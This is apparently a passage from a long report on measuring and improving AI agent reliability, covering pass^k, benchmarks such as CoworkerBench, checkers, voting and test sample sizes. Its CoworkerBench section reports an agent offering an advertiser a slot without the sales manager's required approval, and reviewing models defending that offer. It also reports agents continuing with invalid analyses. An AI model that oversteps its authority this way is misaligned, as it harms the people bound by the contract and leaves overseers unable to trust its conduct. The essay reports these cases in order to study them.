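A 99% target can be unfair to agents, because people don't meet it on these tasks either. People succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts (51%) at Kwa and colleagues' longer tasks, and in 236 of 249 attempts (95%) even at the tasks that take between one and 30 seconds. By the same standard, METR's professionals would have no measured 99% horizon.

Human success does seem to decline differently. Ord read the human results as a success rate of about 50% on tasks of an hour and a half and above 20% on tasks of 12 hours. A constant hazard rate would predict 0.4% at 12 hours. (Ord's essay gives 6.25% because it halves the success rate each time the task length doubles, instead of every hour and a half.) Hamilton's shape for humans is about 0.37, lower than for any group of agents. By these curves, a person with the same 50% horizon as an agent would do better than the agent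 on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

The human curve has a 50% horizon of an hour and a half and a shape of 0.37. Extending it to 99% reliability implies that people are that reliable only on tasks shorter than a tenth of a second, yet surgeons and bank clerks are evidently that reliable on much longer tasks. The human results combine people of different ability with tasks of different difficulty, and Ord pointed out that mixing people is enough to produce a slow decline in success even if each person has a constant hazard rate. Agents' results also mix tasks, so extending their curve to 99% is no safer.

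The human baseline is weak in other ways. METR asked people to finish as quickly as possible, which gave them little reason to check their work. They knew much less about each task than someone who does similar work as a regular job, and some gave up or ran out of time. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the maintainers to make changes to METR's own software. A 51% success rate under these conditions is therefore a poor guide to what an experienced employee would achieve with colleagues to check the work.

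Human failures also affect the horizons, because METR averages only the times of successful attempts. If three people finish a task in two hours and a fourth gives up after six, the task probably takes a typical person more than two hours. When ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for failed attempts in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, models' horizons rose by 28% to 47%, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. These corrections are small compared with the twelvefold difference between the curves' estimates of the 99% horizon.

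An employer choosing between an agent and a contractor needs to compare their success rates on the same work, and may reasonably choose an agent that succeeds well under 99% of the time. But a bank estimating how many wrong payments an agent will send needs the agent's own error rate on payments, regardless of how often a contractor would make mistakes.

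## Solving a task once and solving it every time

A bank has to watch an agent attempt the same payment many times to learn how often it gets that kind of payment wrong. Most benchmark scores average over many tasks, each run once or a few times. An agent that might fail any task and one that fails only certain tasks could both average 70%.

### Counting repeated runs

Pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds, comes from code generation. OpenAI researchers used it in 2021 to score a model that wrote short programs, where one correct program is enough if a test can identify it. In 2024, τ-bench introduced pass^k, the chance that all $k$ runs succeed. In this benchmark, an agent serves simulated customers under a company's rules. A company handles the same kind of request thousands of times, and a correct refund for one customer doesn't make up for a wrong refund for another.

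*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) sets out the usual estimators. If an agent makes $n$ runs at a task and $c$ of them succeed, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass}^k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},$$

where $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ runs out of $n$. Suppose seven runs out of ten succeed. There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten runs. In 35 of them all three runs are successes, and in one all three are failures. The estimate of pass^3 is therefore 35/120, or 29%, and that of pass@3 is 119/120, or 99%. A benchmark then averages these figures over its tasks.

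Cubing the observed 70% would be simpler and would give 34%, but this shortcut overestimates pass^3 on average. For example, an agent that succeeds half the time has a true pass^3 of 12.5%. If it runs only once, its observed success rate is equally likely to be 0% or 100%, so the cube of that rate averages 50%. More runs reduce the error but don't eliminate it.

The formulas assume the runs are interchangeable, so no attempt changes the conditions for a later one. For a payment that happens only once, pass^k describes how the agent would perform on many fresh copies of that payment task.

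Many papers don't run each task more than once. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), which uses ten runs on each of 500 tasks, says that researchers often report only the success rate for a single attempt and too often estimate that rate from one run.

### Two agents with the same average

An erratic agent might solve each task on 70% of attempts, while a consistent agent might always solve the same 70% of tasks and never solve the others.

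| | Erratic agent | Consistent agent |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 70% | 70% |
| At least one of three runs | 97% | 70% |
| All three runs | 34% | 70% |
| All eight runs | 6% | 70% |

The consistent agent has a large advantage on work that allows no second attempt, because one trial of each task shows which ones it can do. The average does not show this advantage. If an employer delegates only the tasks that each agent passed in the trial, the consistent agent will never fail, while the erratic agent will still fail 30% of the time.

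Multiplying the average success rate by itself gives the right pass^k for the erratic agent only. Let $p$ be an agent's success rate on a given task, and let $\mathbb{E}$ stand for the average over tasks. If repeated runs at one task are independent, then

$$(\mathbb{E}[p])^k \;\le\; \text{pass}^k = \mathbb{E}[p^k] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[p].$$

For two runs, the left-hand gap is exactly the variance of $p$ across tasks, since $\mathbb{E}[p^2] = (\mathbb{E}[p])^2 + \text{Var}(p)$. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time on half the tasks and 50% of the time on the other half, its average is 70%, and squaring that average predicts two successes in a row 49% of the time. The true figure is 53%, the average of 81% and 25%, with most of the double successes coming from the easy tasks.

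*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (Tran-Truong and Le, 2026) proves the same inequality and its counterpart, that pass@k is never higher than the multiplied figure. It treats the size of the gap as a measurement, since a large gap means that runs share something. This may be the difficulty of the task, but it may also be a prompt template or the state of a cache.

The gap is large in practice. *Beyond pass@1* cites τ-bench results in which OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of single runs but solved only 25% of tasks in all eight runs. (The paper mislabels the second figure as pass@8, which can't be lower than the single-run rate.) If every run had an independent 61% chance of success, the second figure would be 2%. *ORAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of planning and optimisation problems, ran the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro three times on each task. On the 32 easy tasks, its average success rate was 39.6%,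 and it solved seven tasks, or 22%, in all three runs. The same calculation would give 6%.

Multiplication can therefore make an agent look far less reliable than it is at repeating a particular task, but it is still correct for a series of different tasks drawn at random. Both agents in the table complete three such tasks 34% of the time, because the consistent agent is likely to meet one it can't do. Multiplication therefore also works for a clerk's 200 payments in a day, which are mostly different.

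### Tasks that agents always or never solve

Real agents fall between the erratic agent and the consistent one. For example, GPT-5 had mixed results on about a third of the METR tasks near its time horizon.

The same pattern appears in METR's wider data. Nguyen and Fithian grouped the runs by agent and task, and found that in 83% of the groups either every run succeeded or every run failed. If a task's length alone determined the success rate and the runs were independent, this would be true of about 60% of the groups. Even that figure is high, because many tasks are far too easy or far too hard for a given agent. Repeated runs at the same task therefore add less information than independent runs would, and Nguyen and Fithian's preferred model gives them less weight.

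Requiring success on every run also shortens the time horizon. Zhao reports an analysis by Merlet Echavarría (2026), who estimated the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding in all four of four runs. Averaged over models, this horizon was 2.33 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon in METR's older data and 2.39 times shorter in the newer data. An agent with a ten-hour horizon would drop to a little over four hours. Raising METR's average success rate to the fourth power would make the horizon 5.3 times shorter, assuming a log-logistic curve with a slope of 1, so multiplication again exaggerates the loss.

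An agent that repeats the same wrong verdict on every run looks perfectly stable if you check only whether its answers agree. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical reasoning over patient records, reports how often all runs return the same verdict on a case, and splits that figure into pass^k and the share of cases on which every run agrees on a wrong verdict.

### A hundred workdays among simulated colleagues

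*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed recent evidence on repeated success in ordinary work. An agent spends a simulated working day in one of 60 occupations. It starts with a job title, an email address and a folder of documents such as the firm's handbook, but no assigned task. Work arrives by mail, chat and calendar. Across the benchmark's 100 tasks, language models play 482 colleagues with their own roles, authority and goals.

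To make the days comparable, the software lets a colleague act only when the agent contacts them or the script calls for it, and each of the agent's turns takes 30 simulated seconds. The researchers discard any run in which a scripted event did not occur as written. A run passes only if it meets every check. Of the 566 checks in all, 28.6% concern something the agent must not do.

Barres and colleagues tested eleven models, most at two levels of reasoning effort, with three runs per task. These are the results for five of the strongest, each at its highest effort:

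| Model | One run | At least one of three | All three | One-run rate cubed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 68.2% | 84.0% | 50.0% | 32% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 57.3% | 81.0% | 36.0% | 19% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 55.3% | 69.0% | 40.0% | 17% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.0% | 61.0% | 40.0% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.0% | 71.0% | 24.0% | 10% |

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 are close to the imaginary pair with equal averages. Their single-run rates differ by only three percentage points, but Opus solved ten more tasks at least once, while GPT-6 Astra solved sixteen more every time. These figures are rough because they come from only a hundred tasks. The 95% confidence interval for the leader's 50.0% runs from 40.4% to 59.6%.

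The absolute success rates are for work harder than typical office work, because the researchers kept a task only if at least one of four models had failed it during development. Errors by the AI judge probably push the rates up. Two human reviewers settled on verdicts for 150 runs, and the judge disagreed on eight, passing all eight when the reviewers had failed them.

Barres and colleagues emphasise pass^3 because, they argue, a deployed agent has only one chance to get a workday right. That is a good reason to reject pass@3, but for a job that happens once, the relevant figure is the single-run success rate of 68.2%. Pass^3 matters to an employer who will give the agent the same kind of day repeatedly and wants to know which jobs it can do unsupervised.

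### The offer to the advertiser

In one task, a run can fail after nearly all of the work has gone well. The agent is the programming director of a television station. A network broadcast displaces a local show, and the agent has to rearrange the schedule, update the listings and inform several departments. An advertiser had bought time in the displaced show. The contract, which is in the agent's files, requires the sales manager's written agreement before anyone offers the advertiser a replacement slot.

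GPT-6.2 Astra passed all 12 checks in one of three runs, so the task counts as solved under pass@3. In the other two runs, it offered the advertiser a slot before the sales manager had agreed. In one of these, that was the only check it failed, which would earn 92% under partial credit. The agent later wrote that there was no confirmed date, but the advertiser had already read the offer and replied as if the slot were available.

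The failure is typical. GPT-6.2 Astra solved 32 tasks in some runs but not others, and on 16 of those, at least one failed run included something the task prohibited.

Barres and colleagues sorted the checks by what makes them difficult. A check is technical if the agent can pass it alone with what it was given, and organisational if it depends on other people.

| Kind of check | Number | Average pass rate, eleven models | Three strongest configurations |
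|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 238 | 92.8% | 96.1% |
| Organisational, apart from discretion and fairness | 254 | 76.3% | 89.2% |
| Discretion and fairness | 74 | 61.3% | 74.1% |

Among runs with both technical and organisational checks, the three strongest configurations passed every technical check in 79% of the runs they failed. On discretion and fairness, the most common failure was declining to share a secret but hedging in a way that revealed it.

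People find this hard as well. Professionals took the agent's place on 27 of the tasks, some with an AI assistant. The average agent beat them by 26 percentage points on technical checks but by only one point on discretion and fairness, a difference small enough to be noise. The professionals were new to the company and worked against a clock running at eight times normal speed, so an experienced employee would probably do better.

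The models often don't recognize these failures. Barres and colleagues gave five models the records of finished runs, without the list of checks, and asked whether the agent had handled the day well. Four of the five objected to fewer than half of the failed runs. On the two workdays with the unapproved offer, all 30 reviews approved of the agent's conduct, and 19 described the offer and defended it. If a model treats the slot as its own to give away, asking it to double-check its work is unlikely to stop the email.

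### What more reasoning fixed

Nine of the models ran at both a lower and a higher reasoning effort. Higher effort cut failures by 30% on checks that require an action but by only 10% on checks that forbid one. This difference is uncertain because it narrowly missed statistical significance in a task-by-task comparison ($p = 0.052$). Barres and colleagues also classified the failures and found that higher effort reduced cases of unfinished work by 38% but did not significantly change overstepping or leaking.

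More reasoning can also help a model solve more tasks at least once without helping it solve many more every time. With more reasoning, the share of tasks Claude Fable 5.2 solved at least once rose from 65% to 81%, but the share it solved every time rose only from 34% to 36%, and each run cost about seven times as much. For Opus 5.5, however, the share solved every time rose from 7% to 24%.

More capable models may not be better at keeping confidences either. Across 15 models, a broad index of capability correlated at 0.87 with the pass rate on most checks, but at 0.30 with the pass rate on keeping confidences. This result rests on 36 checks, and the difference between the correlations is no longer significant without the four models used to select the tasks and the newer versions of two of them.

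*DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness at holding back in a very different setting. It gave 13 models industrial quality-control projects in which some analyses are valid only if an earlier check succeeds. For example, if a measuring gauge is too imprecise, the agent should stop or change course instead of analysing the gauge's readings. Each such decision came in paired versions, one where the data justified continuing and one where they did not. The models chose correctly 92% of the time when they should have continued and 19% of the time when they should not have.

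The agent often chose the wrong route even when it had identified the problem. In 272 of the decisions where it should have held back, it reported the relevant diagnostic correctly, but it still chose wrongly in 201 of them. The scoring is harsh, because running a forbidden analysis counts as an error even if the report omits the result. Experts who read a sample of the reports estimated that the agent acted on invalid evidence in 47% of such cases.

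The agents failed partly because their instructions did not say that stopping could count as finishing. When the instructions did say so, one agent's success rate at holding back rose from 23% to 79%, but its success rate at continuing fell from 82% to 67%. The other 12 agents still held back correctly less than half the time.

### Measuring reliability apart from capability

Rabanser and colleagues propose that testers measure reliability separately from accuracy, as engineers do in aviation and nuclear power. They define twelve metrics in four groups:

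| Group | What the metrics compare |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Repeated runs at one task: their outcomes, the mix of actions, the order of actions, and the time and money spent |
| Robustness | The usual success rate with the rate when tools fail, the environment changes slightly or someone rewords the instructions |
| Predictability | The agent's stated confidence with its actual success |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how much harm the violations do |

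For outcomes, each task gets the score

$$(2p-1)^2,$$

where $p$ is the share of its runs that succeeded, and the agent's consistency score is the average over all tasks. A task contributes 1 if every run has the same result and 0 if half of the runs succeed. With many runs, the erratic agent scores 0.16 and the consistent agent scores 1. A small number of runs inflates the score, because even an erratic agent will often succeed or fail three times in a row.

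The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the score because an average could hide the catastrophic harm an agent does 1% of the time if it behaves well the other 99%.

In tests of 15 models on two benchmarks, two years of model releases brought large gains in accuracy but only small ones in reliability. Models from different developers were similarly reliable. Consistency and predictability needed the most work.

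Despite this finding, agents could still have improved substantially at succeeding every time. An agent that never solves anything has perfect outcome consistency, and one whose success rate rises from 20% to 80% on every task scores 0.36 before and after, even though its pass^3 rises from 1% to 51%. For a zero-failure task, consistency is useful only when combined with success, so pass^k is the more direct measure. The separate metrics are better suited to explaining why pass^k is low.

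CoworkerBench results show that capability can grow faster than consistency. From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, the share of tasks never solved fell from 39% to 16%, while the share always solved rose from 40% to 50% and the share sometimes solved rose from 21% to 34%. Two runs at the same task had the same outcome 86% of the time for the older model and 77% for the newer one. GPT-6 Astra was among the four models used to select the tasks, which may exaggerate the improvement. Even so, a model can become less consistent as it improves, because tasks it never solved become tasks it sometimes solves before it solves them every time.

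### Why an agent succeeds and then fails

The task is the same in every run, so something else must cause an agent's results to vary. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe et al., 2026) investigates the causes using OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. The paper's agent, built on GPT-5, solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten runs and about 36% in all ten.

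Three small open models still failed to solve tasks consistently after researchers removed the randomness from how they choose words. The researchers made the models always take the most probable token and prevented other requests on the server from affecting the result. The share of tasks solved three times out of three rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for a Qwen model. For all three, it stayed well below the share solved in a single run. A model with no randomness of its own can still act differently if a page loads a moment later or a window looks slightly different.

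Cosmetic changes to the screen had a modest effect on stronger models. They lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's pass^3 from 61.2% to 55.7%. GPT-5's fell from 45.4% to 41.6%, a drop that was not statistically significant, and Kimi 2.5's barely changed.

Unclear instructions mattered more. An agent may read a vague request in two sensible ways when the grader accepts only one. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote the instructions to state what the grading program would check, without giving away the solution.

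| Model | Pass^3, original instructions | Pass^3, clarified instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.4% | 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.2% | 67.3% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 35.7% | 38.2% |

Some of the apparent unreliability therefore came from a mismatch between the request and the test. Employers' requests are often vague too, and few employers could write down every criterion in advance. When a simulated user explained what was wrong after each failed attempt, the figures rose further, to 63.2% for GPT-5 and 63.4% for Kimi, but this setup allowed up to five retries, which a zero-failure task rules out. Clearer wording also helps less when the agent already has the rule, as it did in the advertiser's contract.

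An agent may also choose a different plan on each run, and some plans are more fragile than others. Fixing one plan in advance gave the small models little or no benefit beyond that of removing the randomness, though it did reverse most of Qwen's loss. For the stronger models, the researchers started from the clarified instructions, extracted a plan for each task and refined it over two rounds. GPT-5's pass^3 rose from 57.6% to 65.1% and Kimi's from 38.2% to 42.4%, while Claude's fell from 67.3% to 66.2%. The method requires practice runs at the same task, so it suits routine work that the agent can safely rehearse first.

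## How checking, retrying and voting make a task more forgiving

An agent with 90% step accuracy completes a 32-step chain about 3% of the time if it can't recover from a mistake. The same agent can complete the chain nearly every time if something catches each mistake before the next step builds on it.

### Retrying with a checker

A checker is a program, model or person that accepts or rejects a result before the work goes on. Suppose the checker is never wrong, the agent can try each step up to $r$ times, and every try has the same independent chance $p$ of being right. The step then fails only if all the tries fail, so

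$$P(\text{step succeeds}) = 1-(1-p)^r.$$

If an agent is 90% accurate on each try and gets up to three tries per step, it completes each step 99.9% of the time and the 32-step chain 97% of the time. It needs only about 1.1 tries per step on average.

Real checkers let some errors through. Let $a$ be the share of wrong results that the checker accepts, and suppose for now that it never rejects a right one. A try can end with a right result accepted (probability $p$), a wrong result accepted (probability $(1-p)a$), or a rejection, after which the agent tries again. If the number of tries is unlimited, every step eventually ends in an acceptance, and the chance that the accepted result is right is

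$$P(\text{step succeeds}) = \frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,a}.$$

| Share of errors the checker accepts | Success per step | Success over 32 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no checker) | 90% | 3% |
| 50% | 94.7% | 18% |
| 10% | 98.9% | 70% |
| 1% | 99.9% | 97% |
| 0% | 100% | 100% |

When the checker misses a tenth of errors, the whole chain succeeds 69% of the time with three tries per step and 70% with unlimited tries. After the first few tries, only a better checker helps much. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, made this argument about programs that a model rewrites until they pass a set of tests. More attempts don't lower the rate at which the tests accept a wrong program, so accuracy has a ceiling however many attempts the model makes.

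The ceiling is lower for weaker agents. If a checker accepts 10% of wrong answers, an accepted answer is right 99% of the time when the agent's accuracy is 90%, but only 53% of the time when it is 10%. Stroebl and colleagues found a similar pattern on two sets of short programming problems and concluded that no amount of retrying lets a weak model match a sufficiently strong model's single attempts.

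Retrying can also do harm. If the agent cannot do a step at all, the same checker will accept a wrong result 10% of the time with one try and 65% of the time with up to ten. Stroebl and colleagues found that the best number of attempts was often below ten once they counted the damage from wrong programs that passed. On a zero-failure task, it is often safer to stop after a few rejections and ask for help, because the failure is then at least visible.

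Checkers also reject correct results. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a study of repeated sampling, warns that software tests can reject correct programs as well as accept faulty ones. False rejections mainly lead to extra tries, but each extra try is another chance for an error to get through. If the checker that accepts a tenth of errors also rejects half of all correct results, success over 32 steps falls from 70% to 49%.

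These figures hold only if each try is independent of the others. In METR's data, most agent-task pairs had either all successes or all failures. If an agent always gets the same tenth of steps wrong, a perfect checker will stop it from acting on those errors, but retrying will never get it to the end of the chain.

### Voting among answers

If nobody has a checker, agreement between answers can serve as a substitute. The simplest method is to ask for several answers and take the majority. With three independent answers, each right with probability $p$, the majority is right with probability

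$$p^3+3p^2(1-p).$$

If each answer has a 90% chance of being right, a majority vote among three independent answers is right 97.2% of the time at each step, which gives a 40% chance of completing the 32-step chain without an error. Using five answers per step raises that chance to 76%. Voting works better still if the wrong answers differ from one another, because the right answer can then win without a majority. Arbuzov and colleagues cite an experiment in which voting among a model's own answers raised its accuracy on school mathematics by 17.9 percentage points, with no further training.

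Voting fails when the right answer is rare. *Large Language Monkeys* sampled 10,000 answers to each of a set of mathematics problems. On many problems, the model produced correct answers so rarely that a vote tended to miss them, though a reliable checker could have picked them out.

It also fails when the answers share a mistake. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of right answers among $N$ voters as

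$$\frac{p(1-p)}{N}\,\bigl(1+(N-1)\rho\bigr),$$

where $\rho$ is the average correlation between two voters' results. If $\rho$ is zero, the variance shrinks towards zero as voters join, and the majority becomes more and more dependable. If $\rho$ is positive, the variance levels off at $p(1-p)\rho$. With a correlation of 0.2, a hundred voters give about as much protection against chance errors as five independent ones.

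Different models often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions, and those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer. Giving weak models an equal vote probably explains part of the gap, but the models' tendency to choose the same wrong option widened it.

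*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) sets a limit on what voting can achieve. A vote has to choose one of the answers it receives, so its accuracy can't exceed $1-\beta$, where $\beta$ is the share of questions that every voter gets wrong. Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 competition mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%. The average correlation between pairs of models would have suggested only 2.1%. Because 17 is a small count, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 3.0% to 8.1%. If each step of a 32-step chain carried a 5.2% risk that every voter would get it wrong, no voting rule could complete the chain more than 18% of the time.

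### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used voting to get a small model through a very long zero-failure task. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With $D$ disks the shortest solution takes $2^D-1$ moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. In earlier tests, leading models that had to write out the entire solution usually managed five or six disks and failed almost completely with more than that.

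Meyerson and colleagues made a separate request to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini for every move. Each request contained the current position, the previous move and the strategy, but no earlier history, so the context stayed short. The model returned the next move and the new position. Its error rate per move stayed about the same as the puzzles got larger, unlike the error rates in Zhao's chains of calculations.

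For each move, the system kept asking until one answer was ahead of every other by $k$ votes. If the right answer has probability $p$ and competes with a single wrong answer, it wins with probability

$$\frac{p^k}{p^k+(1-p)^k},$$

and a task of $s$ steps succeeds with that probability raised to the power $s$. The model's error rate was on the order of one in a thousand. At exactly that rate, it would have essentially no chance of completing the puzzle without voting. A lead of two votes would give it a 35% chance, and a lead of three 99.9%. The researchers chose three, which meant more than three million answers in total.

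The system also discarded any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or badly formatted, without trying to repair it. About one in ten of the very long answers was wrong, a far higher rate than among short ones. The filter helped most by reducing shared mistakes. Without it, the first two votes were both wrong on many more moves than they would have been if their errors were independent.

The system completed the puzzle without an error, but one run isn't enough to measure a success rate. The number of undecided moves did fall from round to round, as the theory predicts.

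Extra reliability takes few extra votes under this scheme. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps $s$, so the total number of answers grows in proportion to $s\ln s$. With one error in a thousand, a puzzle a thousand times longer would need a lead of four votes instead of three for a 95% chance of success. The main expense is the million requests themselves. Meyerson and colleagues estimated that GPT-4.1 mini would save thousands of dollars compared with the other proprietary models they tested, some of which made fewer errors. Asking for more moves per request would have raised the cost exponentially, because long answers seldom match exactly and one would need many more votes to win.

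One move needed 18 votes. The position listed each peg's disks from bottom to top, but some answers were based on reading one peg's list backwards, so they had disk 14 on top instead of disk 2. Two of the wrong answers gave the same illegal move but different resulting positions, so the system counted them as separate candidates. If the positions had matched, the right answer would have competed against a wrong candidate with more votes.

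The main objection to the experiment is that the researchers supplied the plan. The prompt told the model to alternate between moving the smallest disk one peg clockwise and making the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. A few lines of ordinary code can follow that rule perfectly. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge both points and say they wanted to study how well models carry out a plan, separately from how well they devise one.

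But besides supplying the plan, they knew in advance how to divide the task and could describe the whole situation in three short lists. Each step also had exactly one right answer, which software could compare character by character. Few office tasks have all of these features. In a preliminary experiment, another version of the system decided for itself how to divide up the multiplication of large numbers. With enough votes, it was right every time on five-digit numbers and about 95% of the time on six-digit ones. That answers part of the objection, but multiplication also has one right answer that is easy to compare.

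### A proof that permits no error

The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the clearest case of a process that can tolerate any number of errors producing a result that must have none. In the formula for an imperfect checker, Lean's $a$ is close to zero, so an accepted step is right however small $p$ is. An author who gets a difficult step right once in a thousand tries needs a thousand tries on average, but the version Lean accepts is as sound as any other step.

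In their statement, the Lean and Mathlib communities explain why the checking deserves so much trust. Two of the programs that checked the proof have themselves been formally proved, assuming only set theory, to be unable to accept a false proof. All the programs worked on an inert export of the proof, so malicious code hidden in the original files could not have affected them.

No such program can tell whether the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, so people had to check that. The statement comes from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it carefully. They had to read only one short statement, whereas a company that wants to verify an agent's work usually has to spell out its requirements for each new job.

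Failed attempts at a proof can even be useful. Live Science's *'This is what happened with Claude and me'* describes how Claude tried and failed to prove the hypothesis in the summer of 2026 but made progress on a related problem. The mathematician Youness Lamzouri then confirmed that progress by a more intuitive method and extended it.

In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, who expects the methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". This is a reasonable forecast for work where a test is easy to run, thorough and harmless to fail. It implies much less about sending a payment or making a promise to a customer.

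### Agents as their own checkers

On most everyday tasks, the agent itself has to notice its mistakes. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 1,259 records of agents using desktop software and websites. They marked 1,403 errors, such as typing a city into the address bar instead of the departure field, and recorded whether the agent later corrected each one without help. Two AI models proposed the labels, and three researchers verified them.

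| Model | Tasks | Errors | Share repaired | Gain in chain length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Desktop | 588 | 45.6% | 1.8 times |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Desktop | 343 | 65.9% | 2.9 times |
| Kimi K2.5 | Desktop | 271 | 60.9% | 2.6 times |
| GPT-5 | Web | 201 | 32.8% | 1.5 times |

The last column is a rough calculation from the chain formula. If only unrepaired errors end a run, an agent that repairs half of its errors can complete chains twice as long at the same success rate. A checker that catches nine errors in ten would allow chains about ten times as long, so these agents were fairly weak checkers of their own work.

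When agents did repair an error, they usually did so quickly. The median repair took two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, although the slowest took 78. In repairs where the records showed when the agent noticed the error, it usually noticed about one step after the error occurred.

Agents completed 60.0% of the tasks on which they repaired every error, 18.0% of those on which they repaired some, and 20.6% of those on which they repaired none. Errors may be easier to repair on easy tasks, which are also easier to complete, so the repairs may not have caused the whole difference. But the last two rates are similar, as one would expect if a single remaining error often spoils a task.

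On tasks where all three desktop agents made errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 64.4% of its errors, and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 43.8%. The models tested date from 2025 and early 2026, and current ones probably do better.

An outside monitor could step in when an agent is unlikely to recover from an error. Duan and colleagues trained a system to predict, as each error occurred, whether the agent would repair it. Its predictions were right 74% to 77% of the time, depending on the agent's model, but it missed 25% to 41% of the errors that the agent never repaired. It would help save time on error-tolerant tasks, but it is too unreliable to guard an irreversible step.

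Agents also have to cope with faults they did not cause. In *UndoBench* (2026), agents completed 83.5% of tasks under normal conditions but only 39.0% when the testers introduced faults. Even on tasks they could complete normally, they recovered from only 46.7% of the faults. Trying again led to recovery in 42.8% of these cases without idempotency and 53.5% with it. Idempotency means that repeating a request has no further effect, so a retried payment does not go out twice. The agents did equally well under normal conditions in both versions, so the gain came from making retries safer.

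### When a second attempt comes too late

Voting and checking can still help with an irreversible step if they happen beforehand. Three models can vote on the details of a payment before it goes out, just as the Hanoi system voted before each move. But this catches only errors that are visible in the proposal. A test that has to observe the action's effect comes too late. According to *Revisable by Design*, a better model or prompt can't make an action that has already happened easier to undo. Developers can make undoing easier only by changing the tools or the order of work, for example by adding a way to compensate for an action or postponing irreversible steps.

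Saved copies allow second attempts in environments the developer controls. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves an agent's context and working environment together, so the agent can return to an earlier point with information from the failed attempt. This raised success rates on long engineering assignments. Restoring only one of the two is risky. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) points out that thinking about a mistake does not reverse the changes it made, and that restoring an earlier state can make an agent's notes about the world out of date. An agent that returns to a point before it sent a payment may send it again. Waghmare and Sufi describe a system that guards against such repeats by recording irreversible effects and using that record to limit what the agent may retry.

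Some errors get past every available checker. In CoworkerBench, the models that reviewed the unapproved offers to the advertiser judged the agent's conduct acceptable every time, so repeating the review or taking a vote would have changed nothing. A colleague with different information, such as the sales manager, could have caught the mistake immediately.

Time also limits these methods. Votes add little delay because a system can request them all at once. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that a task's duration then grows only in proportion to its number of steps. Retries are slower because the agent must wait for each rejection before trying again. An agent that gets a step right 1% of the time needs a hundred tries on average, even with a perfect checker. That many tries is practical for a proof that can take weeks, but not while a customer is waiting on the phone.

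Finally, some tasks give no feedback until the end. The builders of the V-1 missile could learn whether a missile worked only by launching it, and every failure used one up. Even when an agent can retry as often as it likes, late feedback makes retrying very inefficient. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time needs about 36 step attempts on average to complete a 32-step task if a perfect check follows every step. If it learns only at the end whether the whole chain was right, it needs about 29 full attempts, or more than 900 steps. For a 100-step task, the averages are 111 steps with a check after each one and about 3.8 million with a single check at the end.

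## How many tests it takes to show that failure is rare

Checking and voting can make an agent's failures rare, but the rate of rare failures is hard to measure. An agent that fails one task in a hundred has a 37% chance of completing 100 test tasks without a failure.

### The rule of three

Suppose an agent fails each trial independently with probability $q$. It gets through $n$ trials without a failure with probability $(1-q)^n$. After a clean result, a tester can rule out, at 95% confidence, any failure rate that would have made that result less than 5% likely. The highest failure rate left satisfies

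$$(1-q)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad q = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call it the rule of three. Solving for $n$ instead gives the number of trials needed to show a given reliability:

| Reliability to show | Trials needed if none fails | Trials needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
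| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| 99.99% | 29,956 | 47,437 |

One failure in 299 trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 1% to about 1.6%. The tester has to choose the number of trials in advance. Someone who plans 299 trials but extends the test to 473 if one fails would have a 7.6% chance, instead of 5%, of passing an agent with a 1% failure rate.

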